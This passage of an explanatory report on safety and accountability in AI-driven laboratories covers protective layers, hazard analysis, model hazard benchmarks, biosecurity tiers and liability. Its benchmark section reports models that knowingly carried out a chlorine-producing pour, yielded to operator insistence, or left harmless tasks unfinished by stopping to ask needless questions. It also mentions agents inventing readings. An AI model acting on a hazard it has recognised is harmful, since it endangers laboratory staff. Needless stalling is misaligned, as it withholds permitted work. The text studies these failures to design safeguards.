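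Supporters of more autonomy point out that people make mistakes too. Cong cites a 2016 Nature survey in which about 70% of scientists reported failing to reproduce someone else's experiment, and about half reported failing to reproduce their own. Those figures count anyone who had failed at least once, so they don't measure how often attempts fail. In a more direct comparison from QuEra, a specialist and Claude each tuned the same laser, and the results were equally good across most of the range. But the specialist left a disturbance near 220 kilohertz that his instruments didn't normally show, and Claude's settings reduced it about a thousandfold. Claude had checked the whole range after every adjustment, which a person would find very tedious.

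Delay can also do harm. Automata (2026), which sells laboratory automation, warns that a misplaced plate can ruin an overnight cell culture and set a laboratory back by months. In its demonstration, Claude diagnosed a misplaced plate and proposed a fix, and Automata's own software assessed the proposal before carrying it out. This is a vendor's account of one case, but a second program can assess a fix overnight while the supervisor is asleep.

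Cong compares agents to self-driving cars, which crash less often than human drivers in the same places. The comparison is less reassuring for laboratory work, where failures can be hard to notice. A crash is obvious immediately, so anyone can count crashes and compare the rates, but the A-Lab's misidentified crystals looked like successes until other chemists examined the data.

A laboratory can give an agent more freedom based on its record. At first, a person might have to approve every plan and record each one they change. If they change none of the first 100, the share of plans they would change is probably below 3%, and they could move to checking a sample. But a reviewer who had stopped reading the plans would produce the same record. The laboratory should mix a few deliberately flawed plans in with the 100, block them from reaching the robots, and extend the agent's permissions only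 if the reviewer catches them.

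## Which safety checks work without knowing the cause?

Even a reviewer who catches every flawed plan can't prevent a cooling pump from failing. If the temperature in a reaction flask starts to climb, the pump may have stopped, the robot may have added the wrong liquid, or the thermometer may be faulty. Finding the cause could take days, but the laboratory can immediately stop adding reagent and keep cooling the flask. If the thermometer turns out to be faulty, the laboratory has lost one run.

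Safety measures that limit harm work for almost any fault, and they are the only ones that help with faults nobody foresaw. A tray under a flask catches a spill whether the flask cracked, the pump overfilled it or the robot knocked it over. A laboratory also needs measures that prevent particular faults. A barcode check can stop a robot from loading bleach instead of buffer, but it does nothing about a cracked flask.

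### Layers of protection

The simplest protection is to use less hazardous materials, and less of them. Suppose a reaction releases 100 kilojoules per mole and the mixture contains 5 moles per litre, so a litre releases 500 kilojoules. Warming a litre of water by 1 °C takes about 4.2 kilojoules, so if no heat escapes, a water-based mixture will warm by about 120 °C (500 / 4.2), or boil first. A millilitre would release only 0.5 kilojoules. Small vessels also lose heat faster for their size, because a flask ten times as wide holds 1,000 times as much liquid but has only 100 times the surface.

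Tobias and Wahab point out that self-driving laboratories usually handle small quantities, which limits the scale of most chemical accidents. Small quantities don't provide the same protection with living organisms, because a few escaped cells can multiply. A biology laboratory has to rely more on choosing harmless strains and keeping them contained.

The next layer is enclosure and ventilation. A fume hood draws vapour away from people, and a guard keeps their hands out of a robot's reach. Interlocks and emergency stops form the layer after that. A door switch can cut power to a robot arm when someone opens the guard, a thermostat can switch off a heater at 80 °C, and a relief valve can open at a set pressure without electricity or software. The agent should have no command that disables any of these. Limits declared through the Model Hardware Standard are useful additions, but they are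 software and can't replace the hardware.

Two safety checks help most when they fail for different reasons. Suppose a heater's software limit and its thermostat each fail one time in 100. If the failures are independent, both will fail one time in 10,000. But if they share a temperature probe that causes half of each one's failures, both will fail about one time in 200, so the thermostat needs its own probe.

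Software has to track what is already in a container to block dangerous mixtures, because a switch can't easily account for the contents. The simulation that Delley and colleagues use to check plans also rejects reagent combinations that could react dangerously and enforces limits on container volume and mixing speed. *LabEvolver* (2026) describes a system that checks each action again just before the robot performs it. The command must be well formed, fit the current stage of the experiment and be physically possible. For example, the arm can't pick up a pH meter while still holding a test tube. If a check fails, the robot stops and the agent receives a record of the broken rule.

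Laboratories already have many such rules, but they are in manuals written for people. In *LabGuard*, Yang, Ji and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to convert these rules into checks on a robot's actions. For example, the model turns a rule against mixing hydrochloric acid with bleach into a check that blocks a pour if the receiving container already holds the other chemical. In simulated laboratories, the rate of unsafe events was 39.5% with checks from the untrained model and 23.8% with the full system. Wrong interventions also fell, from 11.3% to 6.2%.

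A rate of 23.8% is still far too high to rely on these checks alone. The system matched the exact condition in the human-written version of a rule only 23% of the time. Even a perfect rule will fail if the software has the wrong record of what is in a bottle.

### When stopping is dangerous

Cutting the power is a good response to an unknown fault if the robot is only moving plates of dye, but it can be dangerous during an exothermic (heat-releasing) reaction. Chemists often control such a reaction by adding one reagent slowly to a stirred, cooled flask, so that it reacts about as fast as it arrives. An emergency stop that cuts all the power stops the stirrer and the cooling as well as the pump adding the reagent.

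The reagent already in the flask will keep reacting. In the earlier example, the full dose would warm the mixture by about 120 °C. If a fifth of the dose is still unreacted when the power goes off, it will warm the mixture by about 24 °C, which may be tolerable. If the agent has just added the whole dose at once, the mixture could warm by nearly the full 120 °C. *Experimental methods in chemical engineering* (Mocellin, De Tommaso and colleagues, 2022) describes how a loss of cooling water can lead to a runaway reaction, in which heat speeds up the reaction and releases more heat. The pressure then rises, and the vessel may release its contents.

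A live culture needs warmth and often a gas supply, so cutting all power could kill cells that took weeks to grow. If the culture is infectious, turning off the airflow in its safety cabinet could also expose people to it.

The laboratory has to define a safe state for each process, a condition in which the equipment can stay without harming anyone until help arrives. The details of that state depend on the experiment.

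| Process | Stop at once | Keep running | Check before restarting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diluting dye | All movement | Nothing | Positions and volumes on the deck |
| Exothermic reaction | Reagent pump and heater | Stirrer, cooling and ventilation | Temperature, pressure and unreacted reagent |
| Live culture | Robot arm and liquid transfers | Incubator, gas supply and cabinet airflow | Contamination, containment and whether the cells survived |

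The equipment should reach a safe state even if it loses power or contact with the agent. A spring can close a reagent valve when the electricity fails, and a backup supply can keep the cooling on. If protecting people conflicts with preserving samples, the safe state should protect people, even if a culture dies as a result.

Automatic protection is especially important in remote laboratories. Tobias and Wahab want a human supervisor to be able to pause or end any experiment, but they warn that a supervisor who is far away is less likely to notice a problem in time.

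Restarting equipment can be as dangerous as stopping it. If the stirrer failed while the pump kept running, unreacted reagent may have settled in a separate layer, and switching the stirrer back on would mix it in all at once. Releasing the emergency stop should therefore not restart anything. Before a restart, a person should confirm the condition of the contents, the equipment and the guards. They can do this without knowing why the stirrer failed, but if they can't tell what is in the flask, they should dispose of the contents safely instead of continuing.

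### Looking for hazards before the run

Teams can find many of these problems in advance with a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP. Imperial Chemical Industries developed the method, and it became standard after a 1974 explosion killed 28 people at a British chemical plant. According to Mocellin and colleagues, a team takes one part of a process and states what it should do. The team then identifies possible deviations by combining each property, such as flow or temperature, with guide words such as "no", "more", "less", "reverse", "other than", "early" and "late". For each deviation, it lists possible causes, consequences and safeguards.

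The water that cools the flask could stop flowing because of a closed valve, a dead pump or a blocked tube. The flask gets hotter in each case, so a sensor that stops the reagent pump when the water stops flowing protects against all three causes, and against causes the team missed. The team judges the consequences as if the existing safeguards weren't there, so that a safeguard doesn't hide how serious a hazard is.

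Mocellin and colleagues warn that HAZOP's formal procedure can give a team false confidence that it has found every hazard. HAZOP is also often a poor fit for university laboratories because it requires dedicated people with specialist knowledge. Because an AI agent changes the recipe from run to run, the team would have to study the whole range of conditions the agent may choose, and repeat the study if that range grows.

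Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which the engineer Nancy Leveson developed, starts from commands instead. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026), which applies it to a medical robot, explains that many accidents come from unsafe interactions between parts that work correctly. NASA probably lost its Mars Polar Lander this way in 1999. Sensors in the legs produced a false signal as the legs unfolded, and the software treated it as a landing and shut down the engines about 40 metres above the surface.

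The *STPA Handbook* tells teams to diagram who or what controls each process and what information comes back. They then examine four ways each command could be unsafe in a particular situation. For example, an agent might tell a pump to add reagent slowly to a cooled, stirred flask, where the reagent reacts with an unstable compound and gives off heat.

| "Add reagent" is | How this could cause harm | Possible safeguard |
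|---|---|---|
| Not given | The unstable compound stays in the flask and begins to decompose | A timer that calls a person and keeps the flask cold |
| Given wrongly | The pump runs while the stirrer is off, or fills the wrong flask | A sensor that allows pumping only while the stirrer turns; a connector that fits only the right flask |
| Given too early, too late or out of order | The pump starts before the flask is cold | A switch that allows pumping only below 5 °C |
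| Applied too long or stopped too soon | The flask gets too much reagent, or some of the unstable compound remains | A reservoir that holds only one dose; a test before the next step |

The team next looks for reasons the agent might give each unsafe command. For example, the pump may add the full dose but its confirmation gets lost, so the agent assumes the command failed and sends it again. The pump works correctly both times, and the flask gets a double dose unless the reservoir holds only one. A single-dose reservoir prevents this even if nobody thought of the lost message.

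The agent's log may show the stirrer as running only because the agent sent the command to start it, so the safeguard has to measure the stirrer's movement instead of reading the log.

The handbook also discusses who should be able to stop a process. If several operators can stop it directly, they avoid the delay of a chain of command, but each may assume that someone else will act. A laboratory could let anyone press the emergency stop and also assign one person on each shift who must respond to alarms.

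### Do language models recognise laboratory hazards?

An agent that reliably recognised danger would reduce the need for some of these safeguards. *LabSafety Bench* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested 19 models with 765 multiple-choice questions and 404 laboratory scenarios. GPT-4o answered up to 87% of the text-only questions correctly, but no model scored above 70% at identifying the hazards in the scenarios. Those models date from 2023 to early 2025, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones.

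A later test, *LABSHIELD* (Sun, Chi and colleagues, 2026), used pictures from a robot's cameras and gave models 164 tasks in which they had to find hazards, explain them and plan safe actions. People scored 87.3 out of 100, and the best model, GPT-5.2, scored 53.7. GPT-5.2 underestimated the danger in 32.9% of the riskier tasks, compared with 5.5% for people. Models often overlooked clear glassware. GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet had the same multiple-choice score, but their safety scores were 41.7 and 51.2, so multiple-choice scores are a poor guide to how safely a model will plan.

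A model can score low on a test and still do about as well as people. *LabOPBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested broader judgements about evidence from real laboratories. On 100 organic chemistry questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 43.7%, while five PhD-level participants averaged 45.9%.

*SayDo* (Alt, 2026), the newest test, shows that a model can recognise a hazard and go ahead anyway. Alt gave six recent models ordinary instructions in scenes with a hidden danger. Six of the 11 tasks took place in a laboratory. In one, the model had to prepare a buffer from two stock bottles that turned out to hold bleach and hydrochloric acid, which release chlorine gas when mixed.

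The models chose the unsafe action 14% of the time when they only had to say in a chat what a robot should do, and carried it out 47% of the time when they controlled a simulated robot arm. In the laboratory tasks, the rate rose from 14% to 42%.

Three open-weight models account for the increase. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash rose from 2% to 80%, Kimi K3 from 12% to 80% and Qwen3.8-27B from 42% to 90%. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol stayed at or below 10% in every setting, and Claude Fable 5.2 stayed between 11% and 31%.

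In 73% of the unsafe attempts, the model had identified the hazard before acting. More knowledge of chemistry would not have stopped DeepSeek's model, which recognised that the bleach and acid would produce chlorine, poured anyway and planned to mention it in its final report.

Some models also gave way under pressure from the operator. While controlling the arm, Claude Fable 5.2 followed the original unsafe instruction in only 2 of 220 attempts, but gave way in 54 more after the operator insisted. Most models that gave way did so after the first simple reassurance. The two OpenAI models never gave way, but left 32% and 41% of the harmless laboratory tasks unfinished, often because they stopped to ask where to pour the waste.

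Alt tested only 11 tasks, all in simulation, and designed each so that one response was clearly right. Real hazards are often less certain. Still, the results support checking each pour with separate software, as Alt suggests, and requiring anyone who overrides a refusal to name the specific hazard they are accepting.

*Safe-SDL* (2026) argues from earlier test results that safety has to be built into the laboratory's design because models miss too many hazards. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) objects that testing an agent on its own doesn't measure its value as an extra check on people, who get tired and overlook things. An imperfect model can be useful for reviewing a person's plan if it tends to make different mistakes from the person, but it would have to be more reliable to be trusted to control a pump without an interlock.

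### Few public accident reports

There is little public evidence about accidents in automated laboratories. *Steering towards safe self-driving laboratories* (2024) calls for safeguards against everything from near-misses to catastrophic failures, but Tobias and Wahab note that scientific papers rarely discuss laboratory safety. Zhou and colleagues cite US Chemical Safety Board figures of 57 deaths and 227 serious injuries from accidental chemical releases between April 2020 and July 2024, but those figures don't provide an accident rate for automated laboratories.

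The lack of accident reports could mean that accidents are rare, that laboratories don't publish them, or that few laboratories have run long enough to have one. A pilot without injuries is also weak evidence of safety. After 480 plates without an injury, the true rate could still be as high as one in 160 plates (95% confidence). At that rate, a laboratory running 200 plates a day would have more than one injury a day. Near-misses, such as an interlock stopping a run, are more common than injuries, so laboratories could learn more by publishing those too.

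### Laboratories that could make something dangerous

Biosafety rules mostly depend on the organisms a laboratory knowingly handles. An automated laboratory that works only with harmless organisms might still be able to make a dangerous one if someone gave it different instructions. *Automated Laboratory Security Tiers* (Smith, Hanke and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes sorting laboratories into tiers by what they could produce if an attacker took full control. Each tier adds safeguards to those of the tier below.

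| Tier | What the laboratory could do | Examples of added safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| AST-0 | It cannot make, alter or grow organisms, viruses, DNA or RNA | None beyond normal practice |
| AST-1 | It can do at least one of these, but no assessment has found that it could make pathogens | Basic identity checks and screening of DNA orders |
| AST-2 Low | It could make pathogens, or automatically engineer proteins relevant to them | Screening of protocols, sequencing of incoming samples and outside audits |
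| AST-2 High | The same, with added risks such as accepting customers' samples or shipping products | Two-person oversight of critical tasks and isolation of laboratory systems from the internet |

The proposal draws on interviews with 21 people, including laboratory operators and biosecurity experts. Most of these operators and experts thought that current automated laboratories couldn't make pathogens without extensive work by on-site staff, but nobody has formally tested this. The tiers also need testing, and an attacker could split the work between several laboratories in lower tiers.

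Smith and colleagues think staff at current laboratories would probably notice a new type of experiment. They doubt that this protection will last as laboratories become busier and more automated. Most intermediate steps in making a virus also look like routine work, so a person who sees only one step may have no reason to stop it.

Random checks can also miss an unauthorised experiment. Suppose the experiment uses five of the 200 plates that a laboratory runs in a day, and a supervisor inspects ten plates at random. The supervisor has about a 23% chance of seeing at least one of the five, and would still have to recognise it as unauthorised. Software that compares every run with the approved protocols would be more likely to catch the experiment, even if each step looks ordinary.

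Smith and colleagues warn that a laboratory with a legitimate reason to work with a toxin could accidentally make a dangerous amount of it because of an error in converting units. GPT-5 made this type of error at Ginkgo, where it ruined only one plate. A laboratory that works with toxins can guard against such errors by loading only enough starting material for the intended batch, so that a wrong number in a file can't make the batch much larger.

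## Who answers for a failure nobody can explain?

Loading less starting material limits the damage from a mistake, but somebody may still have to answer for it. People use "accountability" to mean at least four things, only some of which depend on knowing the cause: explaining what happened, correcting the record, paying for harm and taking the blame.

| What people want | Does it require a known cause? |
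|---|---|
| Explanation | A full one does. A partial one can still set out what the agent and the staff did, what they ruled out and what they don't know |
| Correction | No. It is enough that the result is unreliable |
| Payment | It depends on the rule. Some rules require proof that a careless act caused the harm, others only that a product or activity did |
| Blame | It doesn't require the physical cause, but it does require knowing what a person did and knew |

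Journals already separate correction from blame. The Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises editors, tells them to consider a retraction when they have clear evidence that the findings are unreliable, whether because of misconduct or honest error. The A-Lab team could likewise classify four results as inconclusive without accusing anyone.

### The responsibility gap

People normally hold the operator responsible for a machine that works as its manual describes, and the manufacturer for one that doesn't. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that this arrangement fails for machines that learn while they work. In one of his examples, a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower one day strands an executive on the 34th floor. Nobody programmed the lift to do this, and the manufacturer couldn't have predicted it, because the lift had changed its own settings since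 leaving the factory. Matthias thought it unjust to hold people responsible for actions they couldn't control. When nobody is at fault, society usually absorbs the loss, and he expected learning machines to make such cases more common.

Matthias argued against having an expert check everything a machine does, because if every machine could have its own expert, nobody would need the machine. The same objection applies to a laboratory that runs more plates than its staff can review.

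A failed experiment widens the responsibility gap. In the lift example, everyone at least knows that the machine made the bad choice. After an unexplained false result, the agent may have made no mistake, because the cause could have been a weak reagent or a technician's error.

The best reply is that people are responsible for deciding to use the machine, even if they can't control each of its actions. If tests show that an agent reports a false result on 2% of plates, the head of the laboratory should expect about ten false results in a campaign of 480 plates. Nobody can say which ten, but the head can add checks, run a smaller campaign or not use the agent. Matthias dismissed such statistics because they don't guarantee that a machine will be free of errors, but a person can be responsible for accepting a risk without that guarantee. He did allow, in a footnote, that a manufacturer might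 be responsible for selling lifts run by such machines without properly advertising their dangers.

Resnik, Hosseini and Hauswald (2026), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence, scientific research, and human values*, also think the problem is manageable. They imagine an AI system that calculates how much weight a roof can bear but fails to account for heavy snow, and the roof collapses and kills 50 people. They argue that the system can't be responsible because it isn't a moral agent, but that the people who reviewed its work, the developers who designed it and the company that sold it all can be. They worry most that nobody will have assigned these responsibilities beforehand, especially in projects shared by several institutions, and that researchers will then excuse a bad outcome by claiming that "the system made that call".

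### The person standing nearest

Assigning somebody a role creates a different risk, that they will be blamed for the failure of an automated system they had little control over. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2016) calls this a "moral crumple zone". The human operator absorbs the blame and protects the reputation of the technology, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Her cases include the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009.

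In a self-driving laboratory, the nearest person is often junior. At the A-Lab, a graduate student gets the message when the robots stop at night. Suppose the student checks the cameras, sees nothing wrong and restarts the run, and the data later turn out to be false. The log will record that a named person approved the restart, but not that the cameras couldn't show the inside of the tubes or that the student had no authority to cancel the campaign.

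It is fair to hold someone responsible because of their role only if they can do something about the risk. Before naming someone as responsible, a laboratory could ask whether that person can see the raw data, has time to read them, and can stop the work without asking permission. If not, the responsibility belongs with whoever higher up decided how much staff time and checking the campaign would get.

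### A study director and a separate inspector

Good laboratory practice, a set of rules for safety studies of drugs and chemicals, already assigns responsibility in roughly this way. The US version dates from 1978, after inspectors found serious problems in the studies companies were submitting. Every study has one study director, a qualified person who answers for how the study was done, how the results were interpreted and what the final report claims. Management appoints the director and must provide enough staff and equipment. A quality assurance unit, whose members take no part in the study, inspects the work in progress and checks the final report against the raw data.

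This arrangement works well for unexplained failures. The director must make sure that staff record any unforeseen event that might affect the study, and what they did about it, whether or not anyone finds the cause. The director is responsible for the whole study, including mistakes the director didn't make.

Most research laboratories don't have to follow these rules, and the rules would need some adjusting for an agent that changes its own experiments. Under the US version, the director signs every change to the approved protocol and records the reason. At the pace of GPT-5's campaign, with new recipes on every plate, the director would have to sign several times a day. The director could instead sign once for a range of recipes, like the parameter range in the earlier table of permissions.

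The inspectors can also miss errors. They can tell whether a report matches the instrument's files, but at the A-Lab the files were genuine and people misinterpreted them.

### When does trusting an agent become reckless?

In the United States, a federal rule defines research misconduct for work funded by the Public Health Service, which includes the National Institutes of Health. The government revised the rule in September 2024, and institutions have had to follow the new version since January 2026. Misconduct means fabrication (making up data), falsification (distorting or omitting data) or plagiarism, and doesn't include honest error. The person must have acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly, and departed significantly from accepted practice.

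Resnik and colleagues point out that an AI system has no intentions, so people could label every mistake it makes an honest error. But the rule concerns the researcher's state of mind, not the software's. The 2024 revision defines recklessness as indifference to a known risk of fabrication, falsification or plagiarism. By that definition, a scientist could be reckless in publishing numbers an agent made up, even without knowing it had done so.

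The difficult word is "known". Researchers can hardly claim never to have heard that AI systems invent things. Da Silva and colleagues cite a survey by the publisher Wiley in which 64% of researchers in 2025 worried about such inventions, up from 51% a year earlier. A general worry is still weak evidence that a particular scientist ignored a particular risk. Three supervisors who publish the same false result show the difference:

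| What the supervisor did | Likely judgement |
|---|---|
| Compared the report with the raw files and had a colleague repeat the main result | Honest error |
| Read the report but not the files, and had never seen this agent invent anything | Careless, but probably not reckless |
| Had caught the agent inventing readings twice that month, and published without opening the files | Probably reckless, if the agent had made up this result too |

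Indifference is misconduct only if there is also fabricated or falsified data or plagiarised work, and a contaminated reagent produces none of these. An investigator who can't find the cause of a failure therefore still has to know at least which kind of failure it was. A published number with no measurement behind it may be enough, because someone or something must have made it up, even if nobody learns why. If the raw files are genuine, an accusation of fabrication will probably fail, however little attention the supervisor paid.

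Authors must do more than avoid misconduct. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose rules many journals follow, has told journals since 2023 not to list AI tools as authors, because a tool can't be responsible for the accuracy of a paper. Each author agrees to be accountable for the whole work, which means making sure that someone investigates and resolves any question about its accuracy. Authors can do this without learning what caused a failure. If repeats of the experiment keep failing, they can withdraw the claim and explain why they withdrew it.

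### Injuries, machines and medicines

Employers have safety duties that don't depend on diagnosing a fault. Tobias and Wahab note that US laboratories must follow federal workplace safety rules. These include a general duty to keep the workplace free of recognised hazards that could kill or seriously injure. If a robotic arm swings unexpectedly and nobody can work out why, the hazard is now recognised. The employer has to guard the arm or take it out of service without waiting for an explanation. In the European Union, a 1989 directive makes the employer responsible for safety in every aspect of work, and workers' own duties don't reduce that responsibility. This gives technicians some protection from being blamed for failures they had little control over.

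Machine builders will also face new rules from 20 January 2027, when the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces an older directive. Manufacturers will have no transitional period in which they may choose between the two, according to DGUV's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a guide from Germany's accident insurers. A machine that can change its own behaviour must stay within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at any time. Neither the machine nor its operators may alter its settings in a way that could create a hazard.

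The machine must also be able to record how its safety software reaches decisions, and the records must be kept for a year. Their only purpose is to let national authorities check compliance. They would be little help to a chemist who wants to know why a yield was wrong, because the requirement covers only decisions about safety.

Whether these rules cover a self-driving laboratory depends on what it was built for, because the Machinery Regulation excludes machinery specially designed for research and for temporary use in laboratories. A rig that a doctoral student builds for one project is probably exempt, but a commercial liquid handler that has run every day for five years probably isn't. The regulation also treats several machines that work together under common control as a single machine, and it treats anyone who builds a machine for their own use as a manufacturer. A university department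 that wires an arm, an incubator and a plate reader together could therefore have a manufacturer's duties, including a full risk assessment.

TNW's *Anthropic tests a new standard for Claude* raises a similar possibility for the Model Hardware Standard. In the news site's own reading, a file that limits a robot arm's speed performs a safety function, so whoever writes it may have made a regulated safety component. The regulation's definition covers software only if its maker puts it on the market independently, and a file that a laboratory writes for its own arm might not meet that condition.

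The EU's AI Act will do less here than lawmakers planned. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, published in July 2026, took machinery out of the Act's full set of rules for high-risk AI. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that the European Commission must now write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028. Until then, manufacturers can rely on technical standards written for the AI Act. But the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, lists only one such standard, on quality management, as published.

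Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, object to the delay on behalf of European trade unions. They describe a forklift whose automatic brake fails to detect a colleague, with no record to show whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system was at fault. They want responsibility to fall on the people who design, make and deploy such machines, not on the driver. The machinery industry argued that two overlapping sets of rules would add cost without adding safety. Both sides could be right, since removing the overlap is sensible but doesn't require a two-year gap.

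The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, exempts AI systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research. General-purpose models such as Claude and GPT-5 have many other uses, so the exemption doesn't cover them, though it may cover a research-only agent that a laboratory builds on one. The exemption would stop applying if the laboratory began using the agent to test medicines for sale.

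Medicines have stricter rules. In July 2025 the European Commission published a draft AI annex to its drug manufacturing rules. The draft allows AI in critical tasks only if the model is fixed and always gives the same output for the same input. It bars language models from those tasks but lets them help with less critical work if a qualified person checks their output. Under the draft, an agent could suggest why a batch failed, but it couldn't decide whether to release the batch.

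### Should people approve every plan and all the code?

Tobias and Wahab propose the simplest way to keep a human answerable. People who understand an experiment would review and approve every plan and all code before it runs, and the system would then block changes. They argue that no country holds machines liable for damage, so if nobody has approved an experiment, an injured person may hear only that the AI failed and have no one to sue. They also expect the threat of liability to make people more careful.

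Approving every plan already takes a fast laboratory a lot of time, and approving the code as well would take far more. The earlier estimate for a laboratory with 200 plates a day was ten hours of review a day for the designs alone. If each plate also came with 300 new lines of code, and a careful reader could check 300 lines an hour, the code would add 200 hours a day. At six hours of careful review per person per day, as in that estimate, the code alone would need about 33 people. In practice they would start to skim, and every run would have a signature from someone who hadn't really read the plan.

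Tobias and Wahab anticipate some of this and ask developers to provide visual symbols and short plain-language summaries. Summaries would help, but if the agent writes them, the reviewer is approving the agent's account of the code rather than the code itself. It would be safer to have the summaries written by an ordinary program that works out from the code which liquids will go where.

The ban on later changes is a bigger problem. An agent changes the plan when it lowers a concentration after a poor curve or moves to a clean well because of bubbles. Each change would need a new approval, which would remove much of the benefit of using an agent.

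Approval also wouldn't catch most of the failures described so far. A reviewer might well have noticed that GPT-5 had designed a plate with too much liquid. But nothing in a plan would have revealed the foam at Genentech or the light that turned a dye toxic in the worm scanners.

A narrower rule would achieve most of the legal purpose. One named person would approve the campaign's limits and the software that enforces them, and a person would separately approve each hazardous or irreversible step. The institution would answer for everything that happens within those limits. Anyone harmed could then seek compensation from the institution, which is usually better able to pay than a graduate student.

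### A wasted year

In a hypothetical case, an agent in Laboratory A screens thousands of compounds and reports that one blocks an enzyme involved in a disease. The controls worked, and the report matches the raw files. The laboratory publishes the result without repeating it. Laboratory B spends a year and $250,000 trying to turn the compound into a drug, and fails. Laboratory A then repeats the original experiment five times with fresh samples and sees no effect. The original plate no longer exists, and nobody finds out what went wrong.

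Laboratory A can still explain a good deal by publishing the trace and listing the causes it has ruled out, and it can retract the paper at once. A study director would be responsible for both. A quality assurance unit would probably have passed the original report, because the report matched the files. For the same reason, there is no evidence of fabrication and so no basis for a finding of misconduct.

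That leaves the $250,000. Under fault-based liability, Laboratory B would have to prove that Laboratory A was careless. A well-known test comes from the American judge Learned Hand, who suggested in 1947 that skipping a precaution is careless if it would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. Suppose an independent repeat costs $5,000 and exposes 80% of false results. If a share p of unrepeated results is false, the repeat prevents an average loss of

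p × 0.8 × $250,000 = $200,000 × p

The repeat is worth its cost if more than 2.5% of such results are false. Laboratory A was careless to skip it if the rate is 5%, but not if the rate is 1%, in which case Laboratory B bears the loss.

Laboratory B would also have to show that a repeat would have exposed the error. This is harder to show when the cause is unknown, because a recurring fault would have caused the same error in the repeat. The five failed repeats suggest that this fault didn't recur. Even so, Laboratory B would probably get nothing, because courts in many countries are reluctant to compensate strangers for purely financial losses.

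Under strict liability, Laboratory A would pay even if it had been careful. The table compares its average cost per published result.

| Share of unrepeated results that are false | Strict liability, no repeat | Strict liability, with a repeat | Fault-based liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $12,500 | $7,500 | Laboratory A pays only if it skipped the repeat |
| 1% | $2,500 | $5,500 | Laboratory B bears the loss |

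Under strict liability, nobody needs to establish what Laboratory A should have done. At 5%, it also gives Laboratory A a reason to repeat the experiment. But Laboratory B could have repeated the experiment itself for $5,000 before committing a year to it, and would have less reason to do so if it knew somebody else would pay. Strict liability could also discourage honesty. If ten laboratories had followed the false lead, Laboratory A would owe $2.5 million and might be slow to retract.

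Strict liability makes more sense for injuries. A new EU directive on defective products covers software, including AI systems, that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. If a defect is likely but the technology is too complex for the person to prove it, a court can presume one. The directive provides compensation for injuries and for some damage to people's property and data, but not for a laboratory's lost year of work.

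Incident reporting compensates nobody, but it is the approach most likely to uncover the cause. Suppose 300 laboratories use the same agent, and 30 of them report an unexplained false result in a year. If a tenth of the laboratories use one version of a liquid-handler driver, about three of the reports should come from that group. The group would produce at least eight by chance less than 1% of the time, so eight would be a good reason to examine the driver. No single laboratory could have seen this pattern, and few will report their failures if doing so can lose them money or end a career.

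Aviation has dealt with this since 1976 through a reporting system that NASA runs for the US aviation regulator. Pilots who report an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

In *Just culture*, Dekker argues that a blame-free system can still hold people accountable, and that some forms of accountability improve safety more than others. Someone still has to decide which acts are too serious to excuse, and he warns that leaving this decision to the courts alone can harm safety. A laboratory could make much of this decision in advance. Staff who promptly report a doubtful result would not be punished for an honest mistake, but they would have to help investigate it and correct the record. Deleting the raw files, or telling the agent to do so, would remain a disciplinary offence.
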